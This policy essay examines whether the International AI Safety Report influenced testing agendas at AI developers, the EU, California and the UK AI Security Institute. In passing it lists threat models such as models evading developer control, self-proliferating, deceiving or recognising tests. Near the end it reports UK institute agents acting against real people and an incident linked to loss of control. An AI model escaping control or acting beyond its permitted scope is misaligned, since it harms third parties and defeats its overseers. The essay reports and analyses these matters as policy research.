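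- A systemic risk has to come from the special abilities of the most advanced models. The signatories thought this reading too narrow, because the Act also refers to a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights.

The third argument is the drafters' best one. The legal definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a cheap, outdated model can discriminate too. But the recital gives discrimination as an example of what systemic risks can involve, so the Act did not require the drafters to remove it. The first argument is more relevant to the Report's influence. If the drafters adapted their list to existing company frameworks, those frameworks probably affected the final choice more than the Report did.

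The final code partly reverses the change. When companies look for further systemic risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A company that concludes discrimination is a systemic risk of its model must run evaluations for it. Otherwise, the company must describe how it looked for risks, but the code doesn't require it to test for discrimination.

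The Report could still gain a formal role in that search. Companies must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the Office endorses for the purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the international network of safety institutes as an example. The Office could also endorse the Report, though the 2026 edition would no longer support adding discrimination or privacy.

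Companies already have reason to organise their plans around the four compulsory risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the third draft, lists only these four. So does OpenAI's 2026 framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code. The code is therefore a more likely reason than the Report why OpenAI's plans include manipulation again.

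### California's policy report and SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier AI in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. Newsom presented it as a framework for "workable guardrails" based on scientific analysis (Governor of California, 2025).

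*California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, says the experts sorted the risks into three types. The first is malicious use, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and instructions for illegal weapons. The second is failure, such as false statements that a model presents as fact. These two closely match the Report's first two categories. The experts also considered labour disruption, which the Report classes as systemic.

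Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, also co-wrote the 2025 Report, as a reference in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) shows. He was also a vice-chair for the EU code, in the group on transparency and copyright. The California experts therefore probably took their division from the Report, or at least knew the Report well when they chose it.

The law that followed, SB 53, was meant to put the experts' recommendations into practice, but it covers far fewer risks. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do one of three things:

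- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The first is malicious use in the Report's terms, and the third is close to loss of control. The second could be either, depending on whether someone told the model to do it. None is a systemic risk in the Report's sense, so SB 53 gives developers no duty concerning the labour disruption that the experts had considered.

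SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. A company must therefore run any test it promises in its framework, but it largely chooses those tests itself. The EU code is more demanding because it requires evaluations for each compulsory risk and sets standards for those evaluations.

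### Research priorities

Research plans can follow the Report more closely than laws do because they aren't binding. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a 2025 conference of AI scientists, explicitly builds on the Report but divides the field by the work researchers do: developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Research on assessment could apply to cyberattacks, biased hiring tools or loss of control, so a laboratory that followed the plan would still have to decide which risks to test for.

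## Has the Report shaped what is tested, or have the testers shaped the Report?

The testers mostly chose their subjects first. By the time the Interim Report came out in May 2024, companies and governments had already published plans to examine cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and AI systems' ability to escape control. Later changes on bias, manipulation and human autonomy do not show that testers followed the Report either. But many people worked on both the Report and the tests, so it is often impossible to say who persuaded whom.

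### What influence would require

To show that the Report changed what people test for, three things would have to be true:

1. The writers name a risk, drop one or describe one in a new way.
2. A testing agenda then changes in the same direction.
3. No other cause explains the change as well.

The documents are dated, so the order of events is fairly easy to check. Ruling out other causes is much harder, because a new model or a new minister can affect both the Report and the testers in the same month. A citation is evidence of influence but not proof. The EU code's drafters, for example, cited the Interim Report in support of risks that they could have taken from the AI Act.

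Comparing dates can also miss influence that prevents a change. When the UK government removed bias from its institute's remit in February 2025, the institute kept working on loss of control. The 2025 Report's section on that risk may have helped the people who wanted to continue the work. No evidence shows that it did, but comparing dates would not reveal such influence because the work simply continued.

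### The lists that came before the Report

A year before the Interim Report, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyberattacks
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring or building weapons
- long-term planning
- building other AI systems
- situational awareness, such as recognising a test
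- self-proliferation, in which a model escapes and runs copies of itself

They also wanted tests of whether a model tends to use such abilities harmfully. They left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, because existing accuracy tests already covered it. They also left out "structural risks", which depend heavily on society and the economy, because "model evaluation sheds less light on these risks". They cite a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for that term, which divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure. The Report's malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks are close to that division, which was at least five years old when the Interim Report came out.

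Two months later, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the areas they promised to give significant attention when attacking their own models to find weaknesses. The list covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. It also includes tool use, particularly a model's capacity to control physical systems, which has never had its own section in the Report.

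Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, the policy defined a catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only harm that an AI model directly caused and that could not have happened without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the same figures for severe harm. The high threshold that keeps job losses and loneliness out of developers' frameworks therefore predates the Report.

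For the Bletchley summit, OpenAI said it would track cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2023, it put almost the same four categories into its first Preparedness Framework, where it called autonomous replication "model autonomy".

The Report's closest predecessor is *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published in October 2023, ahead of the summit. The paper sorts individual risks under three headings (societal harms, misuse and loss of control) and discusses "cross cutting risk factors" separately. The Interim Report also has three categories plus cross-cutting factors, and both documents call the danger of biological weapons a "dual use science" risk. Their introductions open with the same sentence, about a technological revolution that will change people's lives, jobs and relationships.

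The outline already existed, though Bengio rearranged the material. He moved bias from societal harms to malfunctions, made loss of control one of three malfunctions, and put six risks into the systemic category.

The UK institute's testing agenda also came from the discussion paper. In February 2024, three months before the Interim Report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that the paper had set out three areas of risk, and that the institute had then chosen its testing priorities in talks with industry and academics. The priorities were chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards.

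The table compares five of these documents with the thirteen risks in the Interim Report. "Partly" means the document covers only part of the risk or treats it as a side issue.

| Risk in the Interim Report | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | White House, July 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm through fake content | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
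| Disinformation and manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product functionality | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Bias | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Labour market | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Global AI divide | No | No | No | No | No |
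| Market concentration | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Environment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Privacy | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Copyright | No | No | No | No | No |

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and some form of loss of control appear in all five documents. Developers and institutes now test for these risks most, but the Interim Report cannot have introduced the testers to them.

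The global divide, the environment and copyright appear in none of the five, so they are a better place to look for the Report's influence. Hardly anyone added them to a testing agenda. The closest example is the international network's second joint exercise, which tested whether models would help people violate intellectual property rights.

For the AI divide and the environment, this may only mean that a model test is the wrong tool. That explanation does not work for copyright, because tests already measured how much copyrighted text a model recites, as Shevlane and colleagues mentioned in 2023. A safety institute that wanted to act on the Interim Report's copyright section could have run such a test with little effort.

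### Bias: the institute arrived first and left first

The UK institute tested for bias before the Report covered it. For the Bletchley summit, its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it suggested this 13% of the time and usually recommended historian instead. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images and found that newer models still produced them.

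AISI's focus soon shifted away from bias. In February 2024 it wanted to build on its bias work, but with a particular focus on psychological effects and people's beliefs. It published no separate bias results from its tests that April. In October 2024, its examples of work on societal impacts were the manipulation of people's beliefs and the safety and usefulness of AI advice. The Interim Report, which included a section on bias, came out between April and October and did not reverse this shift.

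The government then removed bias from the institute's remit in February 2025, weeks after the 2025 Report had called it a well-established harm. The Report dropped the subject a year later, so if either influenced the other, the institute influenced the Report.

It is not certain that either shaped the other. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to wide consultation and to the work of the UN panel, and the 2026 edition also dropped the environment and copyright, which the British decision did not concern. Still, the dates suggest that the testers may have influenced the Report. According to the list of contributors in the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, planning ran from February to July 2025. It began the same month the UK renamed its institute, and was still under way when the US renamed its own and the EU's drafters settled on a code that no longer made it compulsory to assess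 the risk of discrimination. The people planning the edition would have known that the governments most involved in testing were losing interest in bias.

### Manipulation: the dates fit once

Developers had planned and run tests for persuasion before the Interim Report. In March 2024, Phuong et al. at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on five topics, one of which was persuasion and deception (*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*). They found no strong dangerous capabilities but noted early warning signs.

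In April 2025, three months after the 2025 Report covered the manipulation of public opinion, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Google, by contrast, had added harmful manipulation to its framework by September 2025.

Google's change is better explained by its own research and the EU code than by the Report, though it is the only one of the three cases in which a developer moved in the Report's direction after the Report was published. Google DeepMind's researchers had been testing for persuasion since at least early 2024, so the company had little need to take the idea from the Report. In July 2025, the final EU code also made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk, in almost the same words that Google then used.

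The 2026 edition widened the Report's section beyond public opinion, bringing it closer to how testers had long understood the problem. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues were already concerned about models that persuade people in conversation or get them to act unethically. The UK institute's large persuasion study supplied part of the evidence for the wider section, and the study's lead researcher, Kobi Hackenburg, informally reviewed the edition.

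### Human autonomy: a new heading for existing work

The 2026 Report was the first edition with a section on human autonomy, so it could in principle have started a new line of testing. But the British discussion paper had already raised most of the subject in 2023, under loss of control. It warned that people would rely too much on AI because they trust automated systems and treat them as human, and it described a companion chatbot user who claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". It also cited an experiment with a slanted writing assistant, apparently the same one the 2026 Report discusses.

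The UK institute began this work before the Report's 2026 edition. In February 2024 it appointed Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its research on societal impacts, including how talking to AI systems affects people. Its surveys and trials on emotional reliance were under way in 2025. The institute may have chosen the subject more because it had a psychologist's skills on staff than because of any list of risks.

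Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all issued new frameworks after February 2026, between April and July, and none added a threshold for human autonomy.

### The same people on both sides

The Report's influence is hard to separate from the testers' because Bengio was involved with both. Before he chaired the Report, he co-wrote the 2023 paper with Shevlane and colleagues and reviewed the British discussion paper. By May 2024 he was also on the UK institute's external advisory board, along with a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

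Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, took a similar path. He co-wrote the 2023 paper, reviewed the discussion paper and advised on the Interim Report until he took a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, another co-author, worked at OpenAI at the time. She joined the UK institute in October 2023 and was its chief technology officer by May 2024. Four more co-authors, including Dafoe, informally reviewed the 2026 Report.

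These careers suggest a third answer, that the Report and the tests both reflect the concerns of the same fairly small group of researchers. By mid-2023 this group had worked out which abilities of AI models worried them most. Some of them then went to companies, some to governments and some to the Report, and took their concerns with them. The resulting lists would be similar even if nobody had read anyone else's.

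Shared members can hold different opinions. Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid also reviewed the discussion paper and have been senior advisers to the Report, and Narayanan is a well-known critic of predictions of AI catastrophe. The Report's writers say where experts disagree. But people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree that it belongs on the list.

The secretariat is the most direct link between AISI and the Report, since AISI provides most of its staff. These staff cannot decide the Report's content, but they are colleagues of the people who run AISI's tests.

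### Evidence from the companies' own tests

The Report's writers depend on what others have measured and chosen to publish. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that companies own much of the most recent data on AI capabilities. The Interim Report had no way to include unpublished data, so the companies decided how much of their evidence the Report could use.

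In their summary of the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues base the case for greater concern about biological weapons largely on safeguards that three companies added after their own tests. The 2026 edition opens with a list of key developments, two of which concern particular risks. The entry on biological weapons again cites the companies' tests and safeguards, and the one on cyberattacks cites security analyses by AI companies.

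This can produce a loop, even if nobody puts pressure on the Report's writers. A company tests for biological weapons because it fears them and knows how to test for them. When it publishes the results, the writers have more to say about biological weapons than about, for example, surveillance. Governments then read that the evidence on biological weapons is growing and ask for more tests.

Companies may also slant the results. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems, so there is more reason to doubt reassuring results than alarming ones. A company has little to gain from falsely reporting that its model might help someone build a weapon, although the claim may give it a reputation for impressive technology.

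The feedback loop between the Report and testing cannot explain the whole list of risks. If the writers had chosen risks by the amount of evidence, they would have kept bias and dropped loss of control, for which there was little data outside laboratories. They also kept labour market impacts in 2026, although no developer has a threshold for them.

### Other reasons why agendas change

New capabilities often explain a change in testing better than any document. The UK institute tracked language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. That rise alone gave testers reason to work on biology. In May 2024, the institute's chair expected that the next models might carry out tasks as well as supply information, so its researchers were building tests for agents. The Interim Report named agents as a risk factor in the same month, in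 response to the same technology.

Incidents influence testing even faster. The 2026 Report had a full section on loss of control, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did more to make the issue urgent. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. That summer, the UK institute also changed how it runs dangerous tests, after its own agents had acted against real people and organisations.

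National security has become the main reason for testing in the United States. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Both interventions came after the United States declined to support the 2026 Report, so a government can push hard for tests without endorsing the Report. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot compare it with the Report's list.

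Ease of testing was also a factor from the start, as the exclusion of structural risks in 2023 shows. In February 2024, the UK institute said it would begin with risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it could hire people or find a partner with the necessary skills.

All four causes favor testing for cyberattacks: models are improving quickly, there have been incidents, security agencies care, and a computcan score the test. Any effect the Report had would be hard to separate from these. Its influence would be easier to detect in testing for risks to human autonomy, which interest security agencies little and are slow to measure. If developers or several institutes had begun testing for these risks soon after February 2026, the Report would have been a plausible cause. The developers did not, and the UK institute had already begun.

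### How scientific assessments gain influence elsewhere

Scholars have studied this question for environmental assessments, which are much older. David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, and Ronald Mitchell and colleagues (2006), in *Global Environmental Assessments*, found that an assessment is more likely to influence people who see three qualities in it:

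- Salience: it bears on a decision they have to make, and it arrives in time.
- Credibility: they trust the science.
- Legitimacy: they think the process was fair and took account of their interests and views.

An assessment can have one of these qualities for some readers and lack it for others. Trying to improve one quality can also damage another. For example, bringing in more governments may make a report more legitimate but delay it until it is too late to inform the decision.

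The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) special report on 1.5°C of warming had all three for many governments. They had asked for it in December 2015, when they adopted the Paris Agreement. It came out in October 2018 and contained figures that a ministry could use. To limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world had to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. A week later, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the national target was still adequate, and in June 2019 the UK made net zero by 2050 its legal target.

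This case nearly meets the three conditions for influence. The IPCC described the goal in a new way, policy moved in the same direction, and the ministers referred to the report in their request. Public protests and the Paris Agreement also played a part, but neither explains the timing of the request as well as the report does.

Even so, at the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the special report and wanted only to "note" it. The ministers at the Seoul AI summit also used the more cautious "note" for the Interim Report.

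The ozone assessments were tied even more closely to decisions. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to use expert assessments to review their controls at least every four years. After the first round of assessments, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out the main chemicals, CFCs, in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Industry participation does not have to weaken an assessment, since experts from companies that used CFCs served on the technical panels and helped establish which uses had substitutes.

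### Where the comparison fails

The Report is timely, but its salience is limited because no treaty ties it to a decision. Governments met after the ozone panels finished an assessment and could tighten a limit at that meeting. They also have a summit when Bengio publishes an edition of the Report, but no rule requires them to decide anything there, let alone what their institutes should test.

Governments also commit themselves more to an IPCC report. Officials from 195 member states approve its summary for policymakers line by line, and Pouget and colleagues consider this political support one reason countries build the findings into their policies. Officials who have spent a week negotiating the wording cannot easily disown it later. The Report does not require this approval from governments.

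The IPCC's approval process has drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues estimate that a full assessment takes five to seven years, and they note accusations that political compromise has made some of the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. An AI assessment that took as long would be too slow to be useful to testers. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, and the UK institute's hardest cyber test of 2026 lasted only until new models arrived.

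Access to evidence also differs. Scientists in many countries can measure carbon dioxide or ozone with their own instruments, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. An AI assessment therefore depends more on companies it might harm than climate science depends on oil companies.

Of the three qualities, the Report is probably strongest on credibility, because its writers are independent and it has many reviewers. But *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which draws lessons from the IPCC for AI, points out that experts disagree most about extreme risks. These are the risks that developers test for most, and a review of scientific agreement can offer the least firm guidance on them.

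The Report's legitimacy is weaker. Pouget and colleagues objected that only a few dozen countries, mostly high-income, took part in the Interim Report and that the UK set the rules alone. They also predicted that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that fear missing out on the technology. The New Delhi declaration fits that prediction, since its themes include access and skills and it does not mention the Report.

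They proposed two assessments as a remedy. The UN and its member states would write a broad, slow one, and independent scientists would continue with a fast, narrow one. The 2026 Report and the UN's scientific panel now divide the subject in much the same way, except that the UN does not approve its panel's findings either. No international assessment of AI has yet had the kind of government commitment that helped the IPCC.

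### The best case for influence

The strongest case for the Report's influence is that it shaped how people talk about testing, more than what they test. The California experts sorted risks much as the Report does, and one of them had helped write the Report. Civil society groups cited the 2025 Report's list of established harms when arguing against the drafters of the EU code. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw recommended model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, although his country's summit had other priorities. Those ideas came from testers, but the Report gave him an occasion to endorse them.

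Meta's framework may be the best single example of the Report's influence. In April 2026, two months after the 2026 Report, Meta added loss of control to the framework and defined it partly by whether people can feasibly regain control. The Report's definition also depends on this, but the EU code's does not. Meta had reviewed a draft of the Report. It had other reasons to add loss of control, including the EU code and California's SB 53, but neither explains that part of the definition. The Report may have affected what Meta counts as a loss of control, which affects what its testers look for.

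The Report also draws attention to missing evidence, whereas companies publish the tests they have run and nobody expects them to list the ones they haven't. The 2026 Report discusses evidence gaps for all eight risks and warns of an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use. The safety institutes' recent work on how to run sound tests deals with the same problem. Testers might well have worked on this problem anyway, so this is only weak evidence of the Report's influence, but pointing out missing evidence is the kind of contribution the 2023 mandate called for.

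Countries without their own safety institute may benefit most from the Report. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda have nominated panel members but do not belong to the international network of safety institutes. Their ministries cannot test a new model before its release, and few of their officials have time to read hundreds of technical papers. From the Report, they can learn which test results to ask for and how far to trust those results. This could shape what these governments demand from the companies that sell them AI systems. So far, though, none of them appears to have started a testing programme because of the Report.

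### The best case against

The Interim Report's findings are the best argument that testers were not following it. It described scams and fake content as relatively well-documented and bias as well-evidenced. It found no strong evidence that current models helped people make biological weapons, and no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. Experts broadly agreed that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

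A tester who took priorities from that assessment would have started with fraud and bias. The UK institute and the large developers instead concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, as they had planned to do in 2023. They wanted to find severe dangers before these became real. That was a defensible reason, but it did not come from the Report, which explicitly made no recommendation about how much caution to exercise.

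In later years, too, few testers adopted the categories that were original to the Report. Where testers and the Report now agree, the testers can point to earlier documents. Developers cite METR, each other and British government guidance as their sources, and the UK institute cites the October 2023 discussion paper. Nearly every domain on today's testing agendas has a documented origin independent of the Report.
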